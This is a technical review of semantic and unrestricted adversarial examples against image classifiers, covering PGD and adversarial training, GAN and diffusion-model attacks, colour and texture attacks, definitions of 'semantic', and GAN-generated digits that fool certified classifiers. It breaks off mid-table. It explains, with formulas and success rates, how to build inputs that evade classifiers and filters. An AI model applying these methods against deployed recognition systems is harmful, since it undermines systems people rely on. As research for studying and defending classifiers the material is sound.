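# Semantic adversarial examples made with GANs and diffusion models, and diffusion models as defences

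## Background: classifiers, adversarial examples and two kinds of image generator

An adversarial example is an input that someone has made or chosen because a machine-learning model gets it wrong and people get it right. In the form that researchers have studied longest, an attacker alters a photograph with a pattern too faint to notice, causing an image classifier to mistake a dog for a lorry, for example. A semantic adversarial example makes a visible change, such as to hair colour, pose or surface texture, that leaves the correct label the same. Such images belong to the wider class of unrestricted adversarial examples, which are realistic images with no limit on how far they can differ from any original. Researchers mostly produce them with two families of image generator, generative adversarial networks (GANs) and diffusion models. Diffusion models can also defend a classifier by removing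 an attacker's changes from an image before the classifier receives it, which is called purification.

### Classifiers and norm-bounded perturbations

A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers, with three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for each pixel (red, green and blue). A photograph of 32×32 pixels has 3,072 of them. The classifier, a neural network with parameters θ, computes one score per class, converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and outputs the class with the highest probability. Training adjusts θ to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label y of image x.

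Training differentiates the loss with respect to θ. An attacker instead keeps θ fixed and differentiates the loss with respect to x, to find whether raising or lowering each of the 3,072 numbers in x increases the loss. Changing any one number slightly has a tiny effect, but changing thousands of them together can give a wrong class the highest score.

A norm-bounded perturbation is a change to an image's pixels whose size stays within a fixed limit. The l2 norm measures that size as the straight-line distance between the original and changed images, while the l∞ (l-infinity) norm measures it as the largest change to any single colour value. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32 photographs in ten classes, the usual limit is 8/255 in the l∞ norm. Every colour value can then change by up to 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest, about 3% of the range.

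Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way of spending that budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat it as the strongest attack that uses gradients alone. One step of it, in slightly changed symbols, is

xᵏ⁺¹ = Π [ xᵏ + η · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵏ, y)) ]

The attacker moves every colour value up or down by a step η, whichever raises the loss, and the projection Π then pulls back any value that has strayed more than 8 from the original. On CIFAR-10 Mądry and colleagues took 20 such steps of size 2 in their hardest test, each time from a random starting point inside the permitted range. (A single step without the repetition is the older fast gradient sign method, or FGSM.)

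PGD may not find the worst permitted change, because the loss surface has many separate peaks, but experiments suggest that it comes close. For several images, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points, and the runs ended at peaks that were far apart but almost equal in height. They conjecture that no other gradient attack does much better, though they concede that isolated higher peaks could exist. Any figure for robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly under a specified attack, is therefore an upper bound on accuracy under the worst permitted changes.

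Their defence, adversarial training, turns the attack into a training procedure. The aim is

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over permitted changes δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

For each batch of training images the trainer runs PGD against the current network, keeps the correct labels, and takes an ordinary training step on the attacked images. With 7 PGD steps per batch, the network of Mądry and colleagues reached 87.3% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 45.8% under the 20-step attack. Ordinary training had given the same architecture 95.2% on clean images, so the robustness had a price. Training against FGSM alone bought no protection against PGD at this budget, which is why one should distrust a defence that has only faced a weak attack. (The percentages are from 2017 and mark where the method started, not where it stands.)

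Adversarial training is meant to protect a classifier only against changes within the chosen limit. Raising the limit doesn't help much because, as Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker who can change every pixel value by more than half the range can turn any picture into uniform grey, which has no right answer. Repainting a red car blue also changes thousands of values by a hundred steps or more, but the picture still shows a car. A pixel norm can't distinguish a change like this, which leaves the object recognisable, from one that erases it.

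### What the attacker knows

PGD is a white-box attack because it needs the target classifier's parameters to compute the gradient. In a score-based attack, the attacker can only submit images and read the class probabilities, and has to estimate how to change the image from how those probabilities shift between queries. In a decision-only attack, the attacker sees only the predicted label. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the adversarial example using the full gradients of a substitute model, in the hope that it also fools the target.

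Under a 7-step PGD attack, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues kept 50.0% accuracy when the gradients came from the model itself, 64.2% when they came from a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when they came from a copy trained only on natural images. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%. An attack success rate therefore means little without knowing the attack setting and, for transfer attacks, how closely the substitute resembles the target.

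### Generative adversarial networks

A GAN consists of two networks. The generator G maps a latent code z, a list of random numbers, to an image G(z). The discriminator D maps an image to a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image is a real photograph. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the scheme in 2014, and *Generative Adversarial Text to Image Synthesis* (2016) gives their objective as

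min over G, max over D of: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where the first average runs over real images x and the second over random codes z. Training alternates. One step changes the discriminator so that it scores real images high and generated ones low, the next changes the generator so that its images score higher. In the ideal version of this game the process comes to rest when generated images have exactly the distribution of the real ones and D outputs one half for everything. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) restates that result and adds the catch: with actual neural networks the usual conditions for convergence fail, and practitioners rely on a collection of numerical remedies. One of them dates from the start. Early in training the discriminator rejects the generator's poor images with high confidence, so in practice the generator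 maximises log D(G(z)) instead of minimising log(1 − D(G(z))).

After training, only the generator G is needed to make images. Its outputs approximate the image manifold, the set of natural-looking images, which can be pictured as a thin surface in the space of all pixel values. A small change to the latent code z usually changes the content slightly and leaves the image plausible, which makes z useful to an attacker. The attacker can backpropagate the classifier's loss through G and adjust z instead of adjusting pixels, as PGD does.

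Many GANs also take a class label as input. The label typically sets the scale and offset of values inside the generator's layers, and the discriminator may have an extra output that works like a classifier. Each image generated this way has an intended label, though people may not agree with it. Truncation, which means drawing z only from the central part of its distribution, gives cleaner and less varied images.

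### Diffusion models

A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it step by step. To train one, its makers first go in the opposite direction and spoil real images by a known amount:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · e

Here x₀ is the clean image, e is noise drawn from a standard normal distribution separately for each colour value, and aₜ is the share of the signal's variance left at step t, which falls from almost 1 to almost 0. The notation follows *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Song, Meng and Ermon, 2020).

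*Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020), which made diffusion competitive for images, rescaled colour values to run from −1 to 1 and used 1,000 steps. Multiplying out its noise schedule gives a share of 0.90 at step 100, 0.52 at step 250, 0.08 at step 500 and 0.00004 at the end. To apply the formula to a single colour value, take 204 out of 255, which is fairly bright and becomes 0.6 on the new scale, and suppose that the noise draw is −0.5. At step 250 the multipliers are √0.52 ≈ 0.72 for the signal and √0.48 ≈ 0.69 for the noise. The result is 0.434 − 0.345 ≈ 0.09, or 139 on the old scale, which is near the middle of the range.

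Training picks a random image, a random step t and random noise e, forms xₜ from them, and trains the network to predict the noise. The loss is the squared difference between the prediction ê and e. Ho and colleagues derived a weighted version of this loss from a bound on the likelihood of the data, but found that dropping the weights gave better images.

Once there is a noise prediction, solving the noising formula for x₀ gives a one-step estimate of the clean image:

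x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · ê) / √aₜ

If the network predicts −0.4 where the noise was −0.5, the estimate for the pixel above is about 0.50 instead of 0.6 (192 instead of 204), which is a fair guess. At step 500, the same prediction error of 0.1 would cause an error of 0.34 in the estimate, because the formula divides by 0.28 at that step. The one-step estimate is poor for very noisy images and improves as the noise decreases. Attacks and defences both use it because it gives a classifier something like a clean image before sampling finishes.

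The predicted noise ê also gives the score, which is the gradient of log p(xₜ) and points in the direction that makes an image at that noise level more probable. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) gives the score as −ê / √(1 − aₜ). Subtracting the predicted noise therefore moves an image in the same direction as the score, towards more natural images.

The sampler of Ho and colleagues removes a little predicted noise at each of the 1,000 steps and adds a little fresh noise back. Song and colleagues showed that one can leave the fresh noise out without retraining the network. Their deterministic sampler, DDIM, computes x̂₀ and noises it again to the next lower level with the same ê:

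xₜ₋₁ = √aₜ₋₁ · x̂₀ + √(1 − aₜ₋₁) · ê

It can also skip steps. Jumping from step 250 to step 100 would take the pixel above from 0.09 to about 0.35. Fifty jumps gave CIFAR-10 images nearly as good as those from a thousand steps. Since no randomness enters along the way, the starting noise completely determines the finished image. This makes the noise a latent code much like a GAN's z, but with as many numbers as the image.

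### Guidance

Guidance adds a gradient to each denoising step so that sampling moves towards a chosen property. In the original version the property is a class label y. By Bayes' rule the score of images that carry the label is the ordinary score plus the gradient of log p(y | xₜ), and a classifier can supply that second term. Dhariwal and Nichol therefore replace ê by

ê − s · √(1 − aₜ) · ∇ log p(y | xₜ)

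with a scale s that sets the strength. (They derive a slightly different rule for samplers that add fresh noise.) The classifier has to work on noisy inputs, so they train one on images noised in the same way as the diffusion model's.

At a low scale of s = 1, with a model that had no label input, the classifier gave the intended classes a probability of around 50%, but the two researchers saw that the pictures did not show those classes. Raising the scale lifted the probabilities to nearly 100%, and the pictures then matched the classes. A classifier's confidence in a class can therefore rise well before the picture shows that class, and an attacker would want to exploit this gap.

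*Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) argues that one can interpret classifier guidance as a gradient-based adversarial attack on an image classifier. Dhariwal and Nichol had reported that, in their own set-up, they could raise the guidance scale tenfold without producing adversarial examples. But their main metric was computed from a classifier's internal features, and *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* raises the worry that guided models do well on such metrics for the wrong reason. Its alternative, which uses no classifier, trains a diffusion model both with and without the label and pushes each sampling step along the difference between the two predictions.

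*Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) keeps the classifier but trains it adversarially. Human raters clearly preferred the resulting images to those made using an ordinary classifier with the same label and random seed. The most likely explanation is that part of an ordinary classifier's gradient changes the prediction without visibly changing the image, and that adversarial training removes some of that part.

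### Starting from a real image

Attackers often want to alter a given photograph, which the generator must first reproduce. Finding the latent code or noise that reproduces it is called inversion. For a GAN, this usually means adjusting z until G(z) resembles the photograph. Meng, He and colleagues (2021) note in *SDEdit* that this sometimes fails to find a code that represents the photograph faithfully. This can happen when the photograph contains an object the GAN never learned to generate.

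DDIM can instead run backwards, because each step is deterministic and small. Running the steps towards more noise turns a photograph into a starting noise, and sampling forwards from that noise gives the photograph back. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values between 0 and 1, Song and colleagues measured a mean squared error for this round trip of 0.014 with 10 steps, 0.0023 with 50 and 0.0001 with 1,000. Taking square roots gives a typical error of about 12 of the 255 brightness levels at 50 steps, more than the whole 8/255 budget of a norm-bounded attack, and between 2 and 3 levels at 1,000 steps. An edit made through a short inversion therefore exceeds the usual norm limit before any attack begins. *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026) compares inversion methods and proposes a new one.

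In SDEdit, Meng and colleagues avoid inversion by adding noise to the input up to an intermediate level t₀ and denoising from there. The noise removes fine detail but leaves the broad layout, and the model then fills in natural detail. Given users' crude coloured strokes, the method returned photographs with the same composition. On a scale where 0 returns the input and 1 ignores it, t₀ values between 0.3 and 0.6 worked well for reasonable sketches; higher values gave more realistic pictures that resembled the input less. Meng and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the squared distance between input and output, which holds with high probability if the score stays bounded. The bound grows with the noise variance at t₀ and the number of pixel values. It limits how much the pixels change but does not guarantee that the picture keeps its subject or label.

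The larger current models compress the image before running diffusion. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, first train an encoder that compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers and a decoder that restores it, then run the whole diffusion process on the compressed grid. Compression by a factor of 8 per side turns a 512×512 image into a 64×64 grid. A single pass through the decoder produces the final picture. Text enters through cross-attention, which lets each part of the grid draw on the words of a prompt. "Latent" can therefore mean either the compressed image or the starting noise from which sampling produces it, and there are attacks that alter each. The restored image looks close to the original but isn't identical, so encoding and decoding an image changes its pixels even with no diffusion in between.

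### What an attacker or defender gets from each

Dhariwal and Nichol's comparison of the two kinds of generator settled the question of picture quality at the time. It used ImageNet, a set of photographs in a thousand classes, at 256×256 pixels. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how far the generated images as a group lie from real ones in a classifier's feature space, so lower is better. Precision is the share of generated images that fall among the real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall among the generated ones.

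| Model | FID | Precision | Recall | Generator passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep (GAN) | 6.95 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 1 |
| Diffusion with class labels | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 250 |
| The same with guidance | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 250 |
| The same with guidance, fewer steps | 5.44 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 25 |

The GAN's individual images were as convincing as any, as measured by precision. But it missed much more of the variety in real photographs, which is the weakness that matters for editing because a generator can't reproduce what lies outside its range. A defender who passes every incoming image through the generator has the same problem with legitimate inputs. These results are from 2021, but the ranking has held. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), a survey of diffusion in attacks and defences, still describes diffusion models as the state of the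 art for image synthesis.

GANs generate images faster than diffusion models. In 2020, Song and colleagues reported that generating 50,000 images of 32×32 pixels took about 20 hours with the original diffusion sampler and less than a minute with a GAN on the same graphics card. DDIM's shorter schedules made diffusion sampling 10 to 50 times faster.

The gap between GANs and diffusion models is wider for attacks than sampling times suggest, because an attacker also needs gradients. With a GAN, one forward and one backward pass give the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to z. A diffusion model runs its denoising network 25 to 1,000 times in a row to turn the starting noise into a finished image, and computing an exact gradient requires backpropagating through every pass. Storing the intermediate values takes memory in proportion to the number of passes, while recomputing them saves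 memory but takes more time. A white-box attacker faces the same problem when a defence purifies images by diffusion, and the amount of computation required is easy to mistake for robustness.

Latent diffusion reduces the computation in each denoising pass, and DDIM needs fewer passes. Classifier guidance avoids differentiating through the denoiser, but it needs a classifier that works on noisy images, and the target classifier usually doesn't. The attacker can instead compute x̂₀, a one-step estimate of the clean image, feed it to the target classifier, and backpropagate through a single denoising pass. Early in sampling, x̂₀ is very blurry, so the gradient is only a rough guide to what the finished image will need.

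## What makes an adversarial example semantic

The usual limit on a perturbation's pixel norm also lets researchers assume that people will give the original and altered images the same label. *Structure-Preserving Transformation* (2018) points out that most attacks that go beyond small perturbations still keep the original's label because the two images look alike. When the changes are large, people may not agree with that label, so the definition of an adversarial example has to include human judgement explicitly.

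### Perturbation-based and unrestricted examples

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, start from the set O of all images that look realistic to people. (The lead author, Yang Song, is not the Song of DDIM.) An oracle o gives each image in O the label that people would give it. The classifier f gives a label to any image at all, realistic or not. With T for a set of test images and ε for a norm limit, the two definitions are

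perturbation-based: all x in O for which some x′ in T has ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) = o(x′) = o(x) ≠ f(x)

unrestricted: all x in O for which o(x) ≠ f(x)

A perturbation-based adversarial example is close to a test image that the classifier labels correctly. People give both images the same label, but the classifier gets the new one wrong. An unrestricted adversarial example does not need to be close to any test image. It only needs to be an image that people and the classifier label differently. For example, an attacker who wants to fool a traffic-sign reader could have a new stop sign made with different lettering and a different size, as long as people still recognise it as a stop sign.

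Every perturbation-based example also meets the unrestricted condition, because its definition requires o(x) ≠ f(x). Unrestricted examples therefore include the faint patterns of PGD as well as large changes. They must still be realistic, so O excludes the long-known "fooling images", which are patterns of noise that a classifier confidently assigns to some class but that look like nothing to people.

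Unrestricted adversarial examples also include ordinary errors. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues misclassifies 12.7% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test photographs, and each misclassified photograph is an unrestricted adversarial example if people agree with its official label.

### Changing colour and texture without a deep generator

Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, introduced the term for images that an attacker may alter in any way that leaves the same object in the picture. With Ω for human vision, and otherwise in the symbols above, the attacker looks for an image x* such that

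Ω(x*) = Ω(x) and f(x*) ≠ f(x)

The second condition compares the classifier's new prediction with its old one, not with the correct label, so an alteration that corrected a mistake would satisfy it. Hosseini and Poovendran also want to count misclassified clean photographs as adversarial examples with zero perturbation, but the second condition can't hold when x* = x. The condition o(x) ≠ f(x) avoids both problems.

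Their attack changes only colour. It describes each pixel by its hue (the position on the colour wheel, from 0 to 1), its saturation (how colourful it is) and its value (the largest of its red, green and blue numbers). It then adds one random amount to every hue and another to every saturation. For example, a red pixel of (200, 40, 40) has hue 0, saturation 0.8 and value 200. Shifting the hue by two thirds gives (40, 40, 200), a blue with the same saturation and value. The red and blue numbers have each changed by 160, twenty times the usual limit of 8. The attacker tries up to 1,000 such versions, beginning with changes of hue alone and gradually allowing larger changes of saturation. The search stops at the first version the model misclassifies, which makes this a decision-only attack.

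On CIFAR-10 the attack, which had up to 1,000 tries per image, cut the accuracy of VGG16, a standard image network, from 93.6% to 5.7%. The network of Mądry and colleagues reached only 8.4%, so training it against small perturbations had given almost no protection against recolouring. A single random shift of hue fooled VGG16 on just over 14% of images, which is a better guide to its performance on odd colours that nobody had selected. Training on colour-shifted images raised accuracy under the attack to 69.1%, but Hosseini and Poovendran expect such a network to remain vulnerable to other semantic changes.

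Their reason for thinking that the label survives is shape bias, the human tendency to name things by shape more than by colour. They show sample pictures but report no test with human viewers. (*SCOOTER* (2025) later put the same attack to paid participants.)

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) introduces cAdv, an attack that changes a photograph's colours more selectively than shifting every pixel equally, which can turn skin green and roads purple. cAdv reduces the photograph to its lightness and recolours it with an existing colourisation network. The network takes hints, which are small patches of colour placed on the image, and the attacker adjusts their colours and positions by gradient descent until the target classifier gives a chosen wrong answer. To keep the picture plausible, the attack divides it into eight colour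 regions and measures how uncertain the network's colour predictions are in each. It takes its initial hints from the true colours of the regions with the least uncertainty, such as a grey road. This leaves more freedom to change the colours of objects that could plausibly be many colours, such as an umbrella.

The second attack, tAdv, adds texture. It measures texture by how strongly the outputs of different filters in a pretrained network correlate across the image, and it adjusts the pixels until these correlations approach those of a source image. The best source was the image of the target class whose features in the network were most similar to those of the image being attacked. The attack takes only a few small steps, which keeps the photograph from looking like a painting.

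With full access to the classifier, both attacks produced the chosen wrong class on about 98% of ImageNet pictures or more. Hosseini and Poovendran's colour shift succeeded on 1.2% in the same targeted task, because an attacker who can adjust only two numbers has little control over which wrong class the classifier picks. Bhattad and colleagues also showed crowd workers pairs of original and attacked pictures and asked which was the realistic one. Workers picked the attacked picture 47% of the time for cAdv in its standard setting and about 43% for tAdv, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the two apart. This is good evidence that the attacked pictures look realistic, but it isn't direct evidence that they still fit their original labels, because Bhattad and colleagues didn't ask the workers what the pictures showed.

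*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) reviews later colour attacks that vary the same idea. ColorFool, for instance, segments the picture by content and recolours each region separately, while ReColorAdv learns one colour function and applies it to every pixel.

### Semantic and its neighbours

Hosseini and Poovendran use "semantic" to describe what stays the same, the object, while Bhattad and colleagues use it to describe what changes, a meaningful property such as colour. A useful definition needs both. A semantic adversarial example is an unrestricted adversarial example made by changing describable features of the content without changing the label that matters for the task. Several related terms cover only part of this definition.

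| Term | Condition | An image that meets it without being semantic |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Realistic, and people and classifier disagree | A misclassified test photograph that nobody altered |
| Natural | Resembles ordinary images | A generated 4 that people read as a 9 |
| On-manifold | Stays on the image manifold, with the true label still the most probable | A generated digit altered slightly all over, in no way one could name |
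| Imperceptible | Viewers can't tell it from the original | A photograph with a faint PGD pattern |

A "natural" adversarial example looks realistic but may no longer show the original class. In *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (Zhao, Dua and Singh, 2017), the attacker samples latent codes at growing distances from the code of a given image and keeps the closest one that changes the prediction. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes the result as natural in the sense that it follows the statistics of real inputs. The algorithm doesn't check whether the picture still shows the original class, so Hosseini and Poovendran exclude such images from their definition of semantic adversarial examples.

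Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, include the label in their definition of an "on-manifold" adversarial example. The classifier must get the altered image x̃ wrong, while the original label y remains the most probable: p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other label y′. These probabilities come from the true data distribution, which is unknown for real photographs. As a substitute, they train a separate generator for each class and change its latent code by at most 0.3 in each coordinate to raise the classifier's loss. The misclassified images they found this way included an 8 without its tail and a pullover without its collar.

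Stutz and colleagues also tested ordinary norm-bounded attacks on synthetic letters, for which they knew the manifold exactly. The point on the manifold nearest to an attacked image was almost always the original letter, so the attack had moved the image directly off the manifold rather than along it. They conclude that on-manifold errors are failures of generalisation, just as errors on a test set are. Many semantic adversarial examples are on-manifold errors, but some are not. A purple frog, for example, is easy to describe and recognise, but no photograph in the training set looks like it.

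A change can be called imperceptible only in comparison with an original. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) distinguish changes that no viewer could detect from inputs that merely look unsuspicious on their own. They also describe attackers whose inputs need to meet neither condition. For example, someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match may crop the picture to get past an automatic filter, because the audience will tolerate a visible change.

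Other papers use "semantic" and "unrestricted" more loosely. *Natural Color Fool* (2022) says that unrestricted attacks usually modify an image significantly but can still give "human-imperceptible" results. *Semantics Preserving Adversarial Attacks* (Dia, Barshan and Babanezhad, 2019) uses "semantics" for whatever a learned latent code captures, and it also limits the pixel distance, so its examples are norm-bounded. *SCA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) treats visible changes of meaning as a defect. It criticises existing diffusion attacks for distorting the scene (in one of its examples, a woman sitting in a sled vanishes), and it calls its own attack unrestricted while requiring a small "semantic distance" from the original. Comparing success rates across papers therefore requires knowing which of these conditions each attack had to meet.

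### Hard cases

A handwritten 4 turns into a 9 as its open top closes, and Stutz and colleagues warn of the same drift from 5 to 6. At some point a classifier that labels the altered 4 as a 9 is no longer wrong, and that point depends on how human judgments are used to decide the true label. Song and colleagues take the majority answer of five crowd workers, who can also say that the image shows no digit. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposes a contest with pictures of birds and bicycles in which an attack counts only if all the human judges agree on the label. If three of five people see a 4 and two see a 9, an image that the classifier labels 9 is a successful attack under majority voting but an invalid entry under unanimity.

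Whether an edited photograph is a valid semantic adversarial example depends on the classifier's task. Adding glasses to a face does not change the person's gender, so if a gender classifier changes its answer, the photograph is a clear semantic adversarial example. A beard would be less clear, because people themselves treat a beard as evidence of gender. If the task is to detect glasses, the changed answer is correct. If the task is to recognise the person, adding glasses should not change the answer, but a generator that adds them may also reshape the eyes and nose a little, and the result can be a convincing face of the same gender that belongs to somebody else. That photograph could still be a valid attack on a gender classifier, but not on a face recogniser, because Gilmer and colleagues require that a picture of a particular person "must clearly still be that person".

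Recolouring a picture of a car seems to leave its correct label unchanged. In one experiment, Bhattad and colleagues let their attack retrain the colourisation network without hints, and it turned the grey road around a car blue. The classifier answered "tench", a fish, although the car was still clearly visible. They suspect that the network had come to associate blue with fish in water. However, the same change of hue could make a lemon look like a lime, and repainting a car matters if the question is whether the red car has left. Shape bias makes colour irrelevant to many labels, but an attack that shifts hues across a whole dataset will include some classes where the new colour changes the correct label.

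Suppose that a classifier labels a photograph of a bus lying on its side as a snowplough, and that nobody was looking for errors. Under the definition of Song and colleagues, the photograph is an unrestricted adversarial example. Gilmer and colleagues adopt a definition in which an attacker must have designed the input to cause a mistake, so for them it is an ordinary error. The contest of Brown and colleagues falls in between, because attackers may win by "guess-and-check", trying pictures that seem likely to fail and submitting one that does. Intention can't be determined from the pixels, but it matters for measurement because a rate of accidental errors and the success rate of a determined search measure different things. For hue shifts on VGG16, the two rates are about 14% and 94%. The bus photograph also has no original to differ from, so its unusual pose counts as a semantic "change"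 only in comparison with typical pictures of buses.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation shows what would have to change in an input for a model to decide differently. In *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023) give the example of a photo booth that rejects someone's passport picture and could show them what to fix. Like an adversarial attack, their method looks for a small change that flips the prediction, but the change is supposed to be a real reason for the new class. If a classifier sorts faces into smiling and not smiling, a good counterfactual for "smiling" shows the face with a smile, so people would change their label for the picture too.

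PGD is of no use for this by itself, since its patterns tell a viewer nothing. Jeanneret and colleagues therefore place a diffusion model between the attack and the classifier. Their filter F lightly noises and denoises an image, as SDEdit does, typically over 5 steps of a 50-step schedule. With y′ for the class they want, they use PGD without a norm limit to find the image x′ that minimises

L(F(x′), y′) + λ · d(x′, x)

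where d is a pixel distance from the original x and λ sets its weight. The denoising wipes out most fine patterns before they reach the classifier, so these no longer lower the loss, and the gradient has to pass through the denoising steps and favours changes that survive them. What survives tends to be visible content, such as a raised corner of the mouth.

Denoising can also alter hair or background, so a second stage marks the regions that have changed most and regenerates the picture. At each denoising step, it keeps the new content inside those regions and uses a suitably noised copy of the original everywhere else.

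The procedure flipped the "smile" and "age" predictions more than 99% of the time on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. It was less reliable on ImageNet, where it succeeded on 47% or 81% of pictures when going from zebra to sorrel horse, depending on the distance measure.

Some of the resulting explanations were bad reasons for a classification. Many pictures that went from "young" to "old" had acquired a frown, so Jeanneret and colleagues photographed one person with and without a frown, and the classifier's output changed. They also found that high cheekbones could make it classify an unsmiling person as smiling, and that red make-up on the cheeks strengthened the effect. A frown doesn't make anyone older, so the frowning photograph is a semantic adversarial example. These trials were tiny, but they show that a method for producing explanations can also reveal attacks. The same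 algorithm gives an explanation when o(x′) changes with f(x′) and an attack when only f(x′) changes, and its loss function doesn't distinguish the two.

### Whose judgement the oracle stands for

The oracle o is defined as a single function with one right answer per image, but in practice researchers ask people to label the images, and how they ask determines which images count. Song and colleagues used a GAN to generate digits that all fooled the classifier by construction, but in one of the tests crowd workers recognised only 48.3% of the intended 1s. The measured success of the attack on that digit therefore depended entirely on the workers' votes. The researchers chose digits and gender partly because crowd workers can label these more easily than the small photographs of CIFAR-10, so the need for an oracle also limited what they could attack.

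The choice of human judges also matters. *SCOOTER* screens participants for colour blindness before showing them recoloured pictures. This is sensible for measuring an attack on colour, but it means the judgements come only from people with normal colour vision. Crowd workers would be poor judges of medical images, and even specialists often disagree about them.

Human judgement can also be wrong. Gilmer and colleagues point out that camouflage and disguises deceive human observers, and that small perturbations can fool people who have little time to look. The label on a real photograph can sometimes be checked against a fact, such as who sat for the portrait. A generated face shows no real person, so its gender label records only how the face looks to viewers, and its identity label can mean only that the face resembles someone's reference photograph.

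## Semantic attacks with GANs

An attacker with a GAN can generate a new image that fools a classifier, or find the latent code of an existing photograph and edit it. Song and colleagues generated new images and paid people to label them, which helps separate the classifier's mistakes from the generator's. Most attacks that edit existing pictures use faces, and few of their results were checked by human labellers in this way.

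### Generating an image from scratch

Song and colleagues use an auxiliary-classifier GAN. Its generator g(z, s) takes a latent code z and a class s, so with s = 3 it should produce an image of a 3. Alongside the discriminator, a second network, the auxiliary classifier c, learns to predict the class of real and generated images, and the generator learns to produce images that c assigns to the requested class. They trained on every image in each dataset, including the test images, because they assume an attacker can collect plenty of images.

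The attack comes after this training. The attacker chooses the class s that people should see and the wrong class w that the target classifier f should output. The attacker then draws a random starting code z⁰ from a standard normal distribution and changes z by gradient descent to lower

L = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂

L₀ = −log f(w | g(z, s))

L₁ = average over the coordinates i of max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0)

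L₂ = −log c(s | g(z, s))

L₀ falls as the target classifier becomes more confident in the wrong class. L₁ penalizes each coordinate of z only for movement beyond ε from its starting value. L₂ falls as the auxiliary classifier becomes more confident that the picture still shows class s.

L₁ is meant to keep the results varied. Any code should give a valid image, but without L₁ the search might end at the same picture for each class wherever it started. On MNIST, a set of 28×28 grey images of handwritten digits, the settings were ε = 0.1 and λ₁ = 50. If every coordinate moves 0.25 from its starting value, L₁ is 0.15 and the penalty is 7.5. L₀ reaches 7.5 only when the classifier gives the wrong class a probability of about 0.0006, so the penalty for moving that far is large and the search tends to stay near its random start.

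L₂ is meant to keep the picture's label correct. Song and colleagues hypothesise that c and f make largely unrelated mistakes, so a picture that f misclassifies but c still classifies as a 3 probably does show a 3. But they set λ₂ to zero in every MNIST run, so only the generator kept those digits in their class. They set λ₂ to 100 in the runs on house numbers and faces.

If the classifier doesn't output w after a fixed number of steps (100 to 500, depending on the run), the attacker draws a new starting code and tries again. The classifier therefore outputs w for every finished image. The reported success rate is the share of these images that people assign to class s, so it doesn't count failed starts.

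A variant of the attack also adds a pixel pattern of limited size to the generated image and optimises it together with z. Ordinary norm-bounded attacks are a special case in which the "generator" looks up a test photograph and only the pixel pattern can change.

### Certified and adversarially trained targets

Two of the MNIST targets had certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof that, for a given image, no change of up to 0.1 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) can alter the classifier's answer. The proofs guarantee that an attacker within that limit succeeds on at most 35.0% of images against the classifier of Raghunathan and colleagues, and at most 5.8% against that of Kolter and Wong.

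Song and colleagues generated 1,000 images of each digit against each classifier, without targeting a particular wrong class, and showed them to crowd workers. By majority vote, the workers saw the intended digit in 86.6% of the images for the first classifier and 88.8% for the second. The researchers say this doesn't break either defence. The certificates cover images within 0.1 of a known image, and a newly generated digit usually isn't that close to one. The result shows that the certificates cover little of the space of readable digits.

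The digit 1 scored 48.3% and 57.3%, and without it the two averages would rise to about 91% and 92%. On real MNIST digits, 99.6% of the workers' majority votes matched the official label, so most of the rejected images were probably badly drawn. All five workers agreed on only about half of the generated images, with slight variation between datasets. Many of the images counted as successes here would therefore be invalid under the unanimity rule that Brown and colleagues proposed for their contest.

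PGD can also defeat both certified classifiers if its perturbations are allowed to exceed the limit. Song and colleagues raised the limit to 0.31 for one classifier and 0.2 for the other, at which point PGD succeeded about as often as their own attack. They then showed people pairs of images, one real digit and one artificial, and asked them to pick the artificial one. People correctly picked the PGD image 92.9% of the time for the first classifier and 87.6% for the second, compared with 76.8% and 78.2% for the generated image. The generated digits were harder to spot than the heavily perturbed ones, but people could still usually tell them from real handwriting.

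The attack also worked against adversarially trained networks. For this test, the researchers made 100 images for each pair of intended and wrong classes. SVHN contains street photographs of house numbers, and the CelebA task was to classify faces by gender.

| Adversarially trained target | Accuracy on real images | PGD success | Success of generated images | The same with added pixel pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
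| MNIST (network of Mądry and colleagues) | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SVHN | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
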